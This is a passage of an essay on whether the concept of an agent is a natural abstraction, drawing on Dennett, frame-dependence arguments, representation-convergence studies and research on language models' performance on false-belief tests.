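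For the category "agent" itself to be a natural latent, it would have to connect different kinds of evidence about one thing. Let X₁ be how the thing behaves when something blocks its way, and X₂ how it behaves when the object it usually visits has moved. The category qualifies if either X₁ or X₂ is enough to tell whether the thing is an agent, and if knowing whether it is an agent accounts for all of the connection between them. It would easily qualify in a world that contained only people and stones, but the real world also contains wind-up toys, sunflowers and bacteria, which may pass one of the tests and fail the other. AXRP's interview with Wentworth discusses two hard cases, financial markets and *E. coli* bacteria finding sugar.

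One way to exclude magnets is the "unity condition" from *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, under which we should explain behaviour by wants and thoughts only when this unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A hungry dog may dig, jump a fence or whine at a door. These movements have no simple physical description in common, but they are all ways for the dog to get food. A magnet's movements already have a common explanation in physics, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. The condition also excludes the thermostat, because one simple mechanism explains its behaviour.

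*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, instead defines an agent as a system that chooses its behaviour for the expected consequences and would choose differently if those consequences changed. A magnet separated from a nail by a pane of glass keeps pulling straight at the glass, but a dog separated from its dinner that way will sooner or later go round. Gergely's test with the jumping circle is similar, because it changes what a jump achieves.

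Both proposals rightly make "agent" narrower than "thing with a natural latent", but neither proves that the narrower category is natural in Wentworth and Lorell's sense.

### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case that agents are a real feature of the world. In his terms, someone takes the "intentional stance" when they predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. The question is whether people who take this stance are responding to something real or only following a human habit.

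Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. He prints rectangles of 900 black and white dots that form thick vertical bars, with some dots the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes fewer, unless listing the exceptions uses up the saving. The shorter description exists whether or not anyone has thought of it, so the pattern is real even if some creatures cannot see it.

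Dennett's example of something closer to an agent is a chess-playing computer that could, in principle, be built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule. An observer could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells, hundreds of thousands of times. An observer who realised that the grid was playing chess could instead look for White's best move. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it would take vastly less work. Dennett thinks we make the same trade-off when we predict people. If someone throws a brick at you, I can predict that you will duck without tracing the light from the brick to your eye and the signals from your eye to your legs.

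Robert Nozick objected that beings much cleverer than us might not need this shortcut. If Martians could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, without ever thinking of us as having beliefs, then perhaps our beliefs exist only from the point of view of observers with limited minds.

Dennett replies, in a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces at length, that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dialled to order 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asks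 him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating, among much else, exactly how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian without the concept of an agent.

The reply convinces me that the pattern is real, but it does not show that every good predictor must use the pattern, since the Martian predicts perfectly well without it. Wentworth's hypothesis also needs the premise that learners have limited time, memory or data. This premise is easy to accept, because every learner anyone is likely to build or meet has such limits.

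Dennett also concedes that two observers, Brown and Jones, might explain the same woman's behaviour by attributing different beliefs to her. Both predict well overall, but each is sometimes wrong where the other is right, and neither can improve by copying the other. Dennett holds that the patterns they see would be equally real and the choice between them a practical matter. This does not contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which is about learners who make the same predictions. But it suggests that learners with imperfect models, as all real learners have, could settle on different accounts of the same agent.

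*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It compares describing a system as a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which does whatever best achieves a goal. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. Both descriptions fit a thermostat about equally well, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is much better described as an agent, because its rule is an enormous list of numbers while its goal is just to win at Go.

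Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. Suppose it makes 20 moves, meeting five situations four times each and making the same move each time it meets a given situation. Their device formula gives these moves a probability of (1/35)⁵, or about 1 in 53 million. If every move was also the single best one for reaching the red balloon, the agent formula gives about 1 in 84, so the agent description is favoured by about 625,000 to 1. If only half the moves were best for any given balloon, as might happen when the triangle just follows the walls, the device description is favoured by about 4,400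 to 1.

This is a good answer to the worry that anything can count as an agent. It distinguishes the magnet from the dog and classifies a borderline case as borderline. However, Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of description.

### Agents relative to an observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think this dependence is unavoidable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that facts about the system do not determine.

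The boundary of a person holding a stick could include the stick or leave it out. Whether something is the source of its own behaviour depends on which variables the observer puts in a causal model, even though a bird seems to be the source of its flapping and a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its collapse. Any behaviour fits some goal. An observer could assign a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees the goal of doing so, and a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A machine that follows a fixed rule does different things in different situations. This counts as adapting if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

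Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. Their examples show that a choice is always involved, but not that different learners will choose differently. A learner that drew the boundary around the front half of a dog would make poor predictions about dogs. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could select frames by their power to predict or explain. If most learners do that, they may well end up with the same frame. Frame-dependence would then do little harm to the natural abstraction hypothesis, except in cases like the stick, where several frames work equally well.

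The essay *Agency is not a natural kind* accepts that agency is among the most useful concepts people have for prediction, but calls it only a lens. It uses "natural kind" to mean a category with a clear boundary, or one defined by a clear property that things have to some degree. It describes people as bundles of impulses and rules of thumb that the concept of an agent summarises, often well and sometimes badly. It also mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard told Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them. This advice was useful even though uranium has no desires.

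A natural abstraction does not need a clear boundary, and every abstraction leaves something out, so one can accept most of this and still expect learners to converge. One commenter replied that evolution makes agency a rather natural concept, at least for organisms that move, sense and handle things. The uranium example is more troubling because it shows that people find it helpful to think in terms of agents even where there are none. That may reflect how easily humans think this way more than anything about the world.

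*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the most direct attack, arguing that learners share concepts almost entirely because they are alike. A learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a person who has never seen a laptop won't have the concept of one. To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for black squares in the middle and white ones around the edge. Both have limited memory, so each needs to summarize the grid. The first will learn to divide it into top and bottom, and the second into middle and edge.

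According to the essay, if the hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical learners have identical concepts. A defender replied in the comments that the hypothesis requires similar surroundings, but not similar senses or goals. Humans cannot see radio waves, for example, but they acquired the concept once they became capable enough. The defender added that finding that capable, general-purpose learners do not converge under different goals and pressures would be a standard way to refute the hypothesis. The defender agreed that a learner could do without natural abstractions by using exponentially more computation or data, but said that reasoning must use them to be both efficient and correct.

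Another commenter put both players on the same board, which gives the first player a reason to learn "middle" and "rim", because it has to predict what the second will do. I think this reply supports the case for "agent" more than the case for most concepts. A learner can ignore whatever is irrelevant to its own goals, but other agents change the world it acts in, so it is useful to keep track of their goals even if it doesn't share them. The argument doesn't apply to a learner that never meets agents, or meets only agents too weak to affect it.

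### Natural or only convergent

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, makes the more modest claim that learners may converge on a concept when they face similar data and similar pressures. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have much the same shape, although their ancestors looked quite different, because they all needed to swim fast. But this convergence depends on having a spine. Squid, which have none, are also successful hunters with a completely different body.

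On this view, learners converge on a concept because they are under shared pressures, so convergence does not by itself show that the concept belongs to the world. The essay separates four layers of environment that learners may share. The table gives examples from the essay and one of mine for the senses.

| Shared layer | Concepts likely to converge |
|---|---|
| Physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causes |
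| Scale (roughly a metre, a second, a kilogram) | Solid things, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles, agents |
| Senses | Those that depend on seeing, hearing or smelling, such as "blue" |
| Human life and language | Chairs, money, smiles, promises |

The author expects aliens to share our concept of an agent if they live at a similar scale and act in similar surroundings. That seems right for the basic concept, since goals don't help to predict how anything behaves at the scale of atoms or galaxies. But some of what babies expect of agents may belong elsewhere in the table. The expectation that agents take short routes depends on little more than space, obstacles and the effort of moving. The expectation that an agent must have seen an object to choose it depends on eyes, and a learner that lived among bats might care more about what an agent could hear. Ideas such as keeping a promise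 may need a human community, and a model could learn those from human text. So even if the core of "agent" is a natural abstraction, a learner could share it with us and still differ on much of the rest.

Convergence can also be shallower than it looks. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but pixel changes that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. The essay describes how Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers on copies of an image at several resolutions. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could also recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes so that it passed for a dinosaur. A network could learn human-like visual concepts, but this depended on a feature of its design.

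Commenters questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. One pointed out that the pressures defenders of natural abstractions usually invoke, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. If every learner faces those pressures, the concepts that similarly pressured learners converge on may be the same ones that the world makes it efficient to represent. I think the objection is correct for pressures this general. The hypotheses differ only when convergence depends on something narrower, such as a camera, a task or a way of training. Agreement among similar learners cannot decide between the hypotheses, because both predict it.

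Commenters also disagreed about similarity. Things that cluster by one measure may be scattered by another, as happens with colours when the system for describing them changes. If no measure is privileged, perhaps no category is natural. A defender of natural categories replied with the example of dots drawn from two sources and then warped until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources. The example suits agents because a hand, a dog and a cartoon circle look nothing alike, and they belong in one category, if they do at all, because of how their behaviour comes about.

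### What evidence would count

To separate natural concepts from narrowly convergent ones, researchers would need learners that agree despite having little in common.

| What should differ | What could otherwise explain the agreement | A suitable contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Quirks of one collection, or the people who made it | Recordings of people and recordings of fish |
| Senses | What a camera happens to pick up | Video and sonar |
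| Architecture | A built-in summary of each individual, like ToMnet's | One network with such a summary and one without |
| Aims | A task that rewards sorting agents from other things | Predicting the next moment and avoiding collisions |
| Ancestry | A shared inheritance | Animals and networks trained from scratch |

The evidence gets stronger as more of these differ at once. The last row also requires that the networks not learn the concept from people through their training data, which is hard to arrange.

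Researchers already compare the concepts of two networks by giving both the same set of items and checking whether items that are close together in one are also close together in the other. One researcher calls this measure "the similarity of similarities". In 2024 four researchers at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that as models improve they converge on a shared representation of the world behind their data. One of the four compared five vision models with 11 language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the more powerful the models were, the more similar their representations.

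Agreement between models trained on the same data may mean only that both have learned its quirks. Agreement across datasets is better evidence, and agreement across types of data, such as pictures and text, is better still. But even models trained on different types of data may share more than it seems. Alexei Efros, a critic of the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain much the same information by design. People also wrote the captions and chose the pictures.

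Some of the best evidence of convergence comes from models of matter. Researchers at MIT compared 59 scientific models, some of which receive molecules as strings of symbols and others as positions of atoms. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports that the models learned similar representations despite their different designs and tasks. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models of how atoms interact. These findings support convergence at the layer of physics, where it is most likely under both hypotheses. They provide little evidence about agents, because predicting how atoms interact doesn't require the concept of an agent.

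For agents, the comparison should include unfamiliar and borderline cases, because almost any way of dividing up the world will separate dogs from stones. If two learners classified ten borderline cases, such as a sunflower or a robot vacuum cleaner, as if each were tossing its own coin, they would agree on all ten only about once in a thousand times. Agreement on those cases would therefore be much harder to dismiss than agreement on dogs and stones. It would also help to have a program search for the clip that one learner rates most agent-like, as the apple and toaster examples suggest. If the other learners don't rate that clip as agent-like, their agreement on ordinary clips was superficial.

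The defender who replied to *Abstractions are not Natural* expects the natural abstractions in an environment to be separate and countable, so learners may use different ones but won't use everything in between. If capable learners with different aims drew the line around agents in many slightly different places, some including rivers and others excluding insects, that would count against "agent" being a natural abstraction in this sense.

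Similarities between babies and other animals are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because both may have inherited them from a common ancestor. Wentworth's *Yes, It’s Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* describes an imaginary early biologist who notices how many animals look like crabs and supposes that they all descend from one crab. Only deep differences between them, above all in their genes, would show that evolution had produced crabs several times. Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks both prefer things that change speed by themselves, but humans and chickens share an ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago. If both inherited the preference from it, evolution found the cue only once, although the fact that both species have kept it is some evidence that it is useful.

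Octopuses would provide better evidence, because their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had very little brain. If octopuses expected unfamiliar moving things to act efficiently, and distinguished agents from other things roughly as babies do, shared inheritance would be a much less likely explanation for the similarity.

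## Human text as the source of a model's agent concept

Agreement between learners is good evidence that a concept is natural only if they did not all get it from the same people. Language models fail this condition more clearly than other networks, because they train by predicting the next word in text written mostly by people, about people who want things, make plans and get things wrong. The models learn to predict what characters in stories will do, but it is much harder to tell how much of this ability they worked out themselves and how much they took from the way people write about each other.

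### How well the strongest models do

Researchers usually test language models with written versions of the false-belief test. For example, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, Anna moves it to a basket, and the model has to say where Sean thinks the book is.

Recent models can do this in stories far more complicated than Sean's. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used stories in which several characters see, hear or are told different things, so their beliefs change at different times. GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions about what one character believed, without being asked to reason step by step. Gemini 3 Flash got 72.5 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 69.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 60.

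The models did much worse when beliefs were nested four deep, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", averaging 20 per cent. People scored 6.7 per cent, but unlike the models, they could not reread the story. Older tests made such questions look easier than they are. If all four characters watched the cake's last move together, the question can be answered from that event alone. You et al. found that only 2.5 per cent of the fourth-order questions in one popular benchmark required keeping track of four separate events.

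Earlier models could pass the standard test and then fail when someone changed a detail, for example by making an opaque bag transparent. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with such changes and found that models trained to reason before answering coped better than other models. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new way of thinking about minds.

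High scores don't show how a model gets its answers. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think researchers disagree about whether these models have theory of mind partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. They compare the false-belief test to the mirror test, in which touching a red dot on its own forehead shows that an animal recognises its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass by touching its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but that would tell us nothing about how children recognise themselves.

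### What a learner could pick up from text

Written language distinguishes agents from other things. The subject of "hide", "steal" or "chase" is nearly always a person or an animal, so a model has to group words for people and animals together to predict which words will come before these verbs. Phrases such as "in order to" connect what someone does with what they want.

Language also distinguishes what people believe from what is true. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" implies that Bo went, but "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" does not. It often suggests that Bo didn't go, because a speaker who was sure would probably have said "knows". The grammar of these sentences is also useful because it puts one claim inside another, so "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" can be true even if Fred stayed at home.

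Stories also provide less obvious evidence about agents, because writers leave out most of what happens in a room and mention what matters to somebody's plans. If a story mentions that a door is locked, someone will probably want to get through it. A reader who had never seen the word "want" could still learn a good deal about wanting from which facts the writer chose to include.

According to the language exposure hypothesis, children build their understanding of other people's beliefs partly through exposure to verbs such as "know" and "believe", sentences with one claim inside another, and conversation with people who see things differently. The hypothesis is only about beliefs, so it does not imply that children need language to understand that people have goals.

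Some of the best evidence that language helps people understand false beliefs comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language after a school in Managua brought them together in the late 1970s. The early form of the language had few signs for mental states. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested adult and adolescent signers twice over two years, using a task that needed very little language. As Scientific American describes it, the signers looked at pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy left, and the other moved the toy. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few mental-state signs and did not show an understanding of false belief, despite a lifetime of dealing with other people. Signers whose language developed over the two years also got better at the test.

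Other studies of deaf people had similar results. Morgan and Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 and found that access to sign language by the age of ten strongly predicted success. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research on deaf children with delayed language, in which vocabulary and understanding of embedded sentences predicted success even on tasks with hardly any words. This suggests that language helps children develop the ability, not just follow the test.

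Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf adults who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their families through gestures they had developed themselves. These "homesigners" could work out what someone sitting opposite them saw, and they passed a "false photograph" test, which requires remembering what a picture shows after the scene has changed. They did as well on both as deaf signers and hearing people with little schooling. But they failed the false-belief tests, on which the other two groups did better, though not perfectly. Lack of schooling cannot explain the whole difference, because the hearing group had hardly been to school either.

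Four people is a small sample, and a test may miss abilities that people use every day. The homesigners got on well with their families and neighbours and showed no signs of social impairment. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, reconsiders whether false-belief tests are good evidence of a deficit in such cases. Still, the results suggest that watching people for thirty years may not be enough to learn to answer questions about false beliefs.

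### Language models as a test of the hypothesis

Researchers cannot raise a child on language alone, but a language model comes close to learning that way. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used one to study how far language could explain people's performance on the false-belief test.

The researchers wrote 12 new stories like the one about Sean and made 16 versions of each, 192 passages in all. In half, the main character saw the object move. Each passage ended with a sentence like "Sean thinks the book is in the ..." or "Sean goes to get the book from the ...". Every passage mentioned each place twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the most recent one. They compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two places as completions of the last sentence.

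GPT-3 favoured the correct place in 74.5 per cent of passages, and people named it 82.7 per cent of the time. The character's knowledge still predicted people's answers after the researchers took GPT-3's preferences into account. They concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability but something else must contribute.

The gap between GPT-3 and people depends on which participants are included. The researchers recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613. They excluded most of the others, 513 people, for wrongly answering at least one simple question about the object's location. Including everyone who named one of the two places lowers human accuracy to 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's. The researchers had planned the exclusions in advance, and three quarters of the wrong answers to the simple questions named neither place, which suggests that those people were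 not paying attention. The higher accuracy after the exclusions is therefore probably the better estimate of what attentive readers can do.

One model's failure to match people is weak evidence about the limits of what models can learn from language. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 models whose weights anyone can download. Fourteen were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the object being moved. The average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, not far above chance, and the best model reached 74.5 per cent. Larger models generally did better, but no model fully explained how the character's knowledge affected people's answers.

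These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and 74.5 per cent is probably not a ceiling, since GPT-6 Sol scored 92 per cent on harder stories. But small open models are better tests of the language exposure hypothesis than the newest commercial models, even though they perform worse. Commercial developers do not publish everything that went into training, which usually includes human feedback and practice at solving problems as well as plain text. Even the small models are trained on far more language than any child hears.

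Language did seem to explain a different effect in the 2026 study. Both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it described the character going to look. This happened whether or not the character had seen the move. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that people may learn this bias from how others use the word, since "thinks" often introduces something doubtful or false.

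### When the ability appears in training

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found the same bias in 17 models. It is clear even in the largest version of OLMo 2, a model whose makers have released its training data, and was stronger still in the next size down. The researchers searched that data and confirmed that the test passages were not in it. After the main phase of training, before any training to follow instructions, its accuracy was:

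| Last sentence | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "... thinks the book is in the" | 98% | 35% |
| "... goes to get the book from the" | 83% | 75% |

With "thinks", the model usually gave the old location even when the character had watched the object being moved. Its nearly perfect score in the first column is misleading, because a model that always named the old location would score 100 per cent there and 0 in the second column. The bottom row is better evidence of understanding, because the model did fairly well in both conditions without a mental-state verb to prompt it.

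Kouwenhoven and colleagues then measured the average difference between the internal states of a smaller version of OLMo 2 for "thinks" sentences and for "goes to get" sentences, and added that difference to its internal states while it read a "goes to get" sentence. This shifted the model's predictions towards the old location, which improved its answers when the character had missed the move and made them worse when the character had seen it. So what the model had learned about "thinks" was directly influencing its predictions.

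The makers of OLMo 2 also released copies saved at many points during training, so researchers can follow the ability as it develops. The model learned most of its grammar within the first half per cent of its training text, but got above chance on false-belief tests only after about an eighth. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared several sizes of OLMo 2 with Pythia, a family of models trained on about a tenth as much text. Every Pythia model and the smallest OLMo 2 stayed at chance, while the two larger OLMo 2 models improved late in the main phase of training. A model evidently needed both enough capacity and a lot of text.

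The best model acquired its abilities in an order partly like the one expected in a child. It could say where the object was and who had moved it before it did well on false beliefs. But Rivière and colleagues also asked it about the character who had moved the object. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta knows where the wine is, but when given "Marta thinks the wine is in the ...", the model tended to favour the garage. It also had trouble saying who had put the object in its first location, although the test is supposed to require keeping the two characters apart.

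### Copying, inheriting or rediscovering

A model's success at predicting agents has three possible explanations. The model may be copying phrases, having learned that "thinks" goes with the place where the object used to be. It may have inherited the human concept of an agent from text whose writers already had it. Or it may have rediscovered the concept independently, because agents produced the text and modelling them helps to predict what comes next.

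Copying would produce the mistake about Marta. It does not explain as well why the largest OLMo 2 did well in both conditions when the sentence contained no mental-state verb. The model could have learned the general plot of such stories without memorising any of them, but its answers would still have to depend on whether the character was in the room.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of a model that do this. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads, small components that each carry information from some words in a text to others. The researchers gave it problems of three kinds:

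- A character has a belief about where something is, and the thing moves.
- Someone takes a photograph of a scene, and the scene changes.
- A Python program stores a list under a second name, and then the list changes. If the program made a copy, the second name still refers to the old values. If it didn't, both names refer to the new ones.

The researchers ran the model on two versions of a problem, inserted one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer shifted. Repeating this for every head gave a profile of how much each one mattered. The heads that signalled whether a belief was out of date were largely the same ones that did this for photographs and lists. The profile for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the one for photographs and 0.87 with the one for Python. A mostly separate group of heads, later in the network, then retrieved the answer.

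The signal also worked across tasks. When the researchers took it from the photograph problems and added it to belief problems, it changed the model's preferences slightly more than the belief problems' own signal did. The signal from Python problems had about three quarters of the effect of the belief signal. On Python problems, the belief signal had only 36 per cent of the effect of Python's own signal, so the three tasks don't use exactly the same process.

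This is strong evidence that the model does not simply remember stock phrases about beliefs, because such phrases would be no use in Python. It is also some evidence that the model does not solve the test with anything specific to minds. The model seems to have a general way of tracking records that no longer match the world, and to treat a belief as one such record. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also does something special for beliefs.

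Qwen seems to handle false beliefs and false photographs in the same way, but people may not. One region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The homesigners could deal with out-of-date photographs but not with out-of-date beliefs. If they had handled both in the same way, they should have found the two tests about equally hard. So a model can match people's answers here without sharing their concept, as Hu and colleagues warned.

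A model that uses a general mechanism to track records would still need to learn that people act on what they believe. Sean will look in the box because he thinks the book is there, whereas a photograph of the book in the box doesn't act on what it shows. The model could have learned this connection between belief and action from human descriptions of people, which would be inheritance, or by modelling the people who wrote the text.

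*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the best case for rediscovery. It argues that predicting text well often requires inferring what its author believes and wants. For example, an encyclopedia might have three kinds of author: those who believe the statements in set A, those who believe the statements in set B, and those who believe both. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes, and nothing in the text identifies the author.

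Suppose the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. A reader who ignores authors can only say that the next statement has a 50 per cent chance of coming from A. But suppose the first five statements all came from A. An author who believes both sets would do this only once in 2⁵ = 32 articles, so the author is 32 times as likely to be someone who believes only A. The probability that the next statement also comes from A is then

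(32/33) × 1 + (1/33) × ½ ≈ 98 per cent.

Training rewards accurate predictions, so it rewards a network for inferring who is writing. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles by three types of author: A authors, who believe one set of statements, B authors, who believe another, and authors who believe both. After five statements, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal activity 98 per cent of the time. That is about the highest accuracy possible, because an author who believes both sets will draw all five statements from a single set in one article out of 16. A third of the authors are of this type, so even a perfect reader would be wrong about one article in 48. Andreas could also make the network write like an A author 89 per cent of the time by starting it in its average state for articles by A authors.

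Andreas describes a similar result with real text. Other researchers had trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to indicate whether the reviewer liked the product, and when the ratings were sorted into good and bad, the unit matched them 92 per cent of the time. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

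These examples show that a network can recover hidden facts about authors without being told that authors exist, but not that it recovers the concept of an agent. The encyclopedia's authors have beliefs but no goals, and they never act on what they have seen. If the articles were lists of readings from three weather stations in different climates, the same calculation would reward the network for working out which station each list came from. Real writers do have goals, and Andreas argues that a model of real text should learn about those too. That is plausible, but harder to test, because real writers also describe goals in words.

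### Why inheritance and rediscovery are hard to separate

A model can both inherit the concept of an agent from a text's descriptions of agents and rediscover it from the behaviour of the text's author. For example, a model can learn something about suspicion from a sentence in a detective novel saying that the butler suspects the gardener. If the novelist has also mentioned a muddy boot for no apparent reason, the model will predict the later chapters better if it treats the boot as a clue that the novelist planted on purpose.

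Even the second kind of learning depends on human concepts. To predict a novelist's writing, the model has to predict how the novelist thinks about characters, and novelists think of characters as agents. A model that learned about authors only from their writing would still be learning from people who have the concept and use it in nearly every sentence. It might therefore rediscover agents while also absorbing the human way of describing them.

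For this reason a text-trained model's success says very little about whether the concept is natural. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent on that question. If the concept is natural, they think a large language model has a 95 per cent chance of learning it. If the concept is a human peculiarity, they still put the chance at 90 per cent, because the text is full of it. When a model succeeds, their confidence that the concept is natural rises to

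0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent.

The model's success may involve real discovery, but it would be almost as likely if the concept were peculiar to humans. Better scores on the same tests would not help much to settle whether it is, since they would also be likely either way.

### What babies know before they have words

Learning from text also doesn't explain the earliest expectations about agents. By six months, babies expect agents to have goals and take efficient paths, but they understand few words, so they can hardly have learned this from sentences about what people want.

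A language model that passed a written version of the swapped-objects test would therefore show that text can teach the expectation, which there is little reason to doubt, but not that a baby could learn it from what babies see. In Warstadt and Bowman's terms, the model has an advantage over the baby because it learns from billions of sentences written by people who already have this expectation.

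The evidence is more relevant to beliefs. Children usually pass the spoken false-belief test at about the age when they are learning to use words such as "think", and the Nicaraguan studies suggest that language contributes to this ability. Language models can acquire much of it from text alone, although they need far more language than a child does.

Whether children's understanding of false beliefs begins with language depends largely on disputed reports that toddlers pass nonverbal tests of it at 13 to 18 months. If the reports are right, children understand something about false beliefs before they have understood many sentences about them, so that understanding cannot begin with language. Language might still help them use it deliberately. But it is then harder to explain why the homesigners, who presumably had the same early ability, failed as adults on tests that used very little language.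 Either the toddler tests measure something simpler, or the early ability does not develop into the later one without help from language.

Someone could consistently be a nativist about goals and accept the language exposure hypothesis about beliefs. Evidence from language models would then support only the hypothesis about beliefs.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Copying, inheritance and rediscovery predict different results if researchers change what a model reads or what they ask it about.

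| Experiment | If the model copies phrases | If it inherits the concept | If it rediscovers agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about agents unlike any that people describe | Fails | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| Train on human text without mental-state language | Fails | Does worse, but may learn from the plots of stories | Succeeds |
| Train on artificial records of goal-directed movement | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

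For the first experiment, researchers could invent a creature that finds out about everything exactly one day late. Its food moves from a hole to a log on Monday evening, and the model has to predict where the creature will search on Tuesday morning and on Wednesday morning. The correct answers are the hole and then the log, even if the creature watched the food move. A model that copied ordinary stories would get Tuesday wrong, because characters in those stories who watch the food move know where it is. Correct answers would therefore be evidence against copying, but they would not show where the concept came from, since a person who had never read about such a creature could also work them out.

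Filtering the training text would be more informative. Researchers would remove words such as "think", "want" and "believe", along with stories that resemble the false-belief test, train a model from scratch on the remaining text, and test it on the passages that end with someone going to get something. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say their explanation of the "thinks" effect still needs to be tested by training a model on data without the standard false-belief stories.

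Linguists have used the method on grammar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that networks could still judge a wide range of constructions fairly well after training on text with every direct example removed. Misra and Mahowald did something similar in 2024 for phrases such as "a beautiful five days". In both cases the models seem to have generalised from related constructions that remained in the text. *Under the Influence* (2026) scales the method up to 5.6 billion words and word fragments. It also reports that when researchers inserted invented words into the training text, models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

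Mental-state language would be much harder to remove than a grammatical construction. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes filters for two rules of English grammar, each of which removed less than 0.25 per cent of the sentences in a 100-million-word corpus. Words about what people think and want are far more common. If they made up one in every hundred words, the same corpus would contain a million of them, and a filter that caught 99 per cent would leave 10,000, from which a model could learn a lot.

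Even a perfect filter would leave in details such as the locked door and the muddy boot, which writers chose to mention because of what their characters wanted. If a model failed to learn the concept from filtered text, that would show that it needed the removed words, at least with that amount of text. Success would show that the model could do without those words, but it might still have learned the concept from the way people tell stories.

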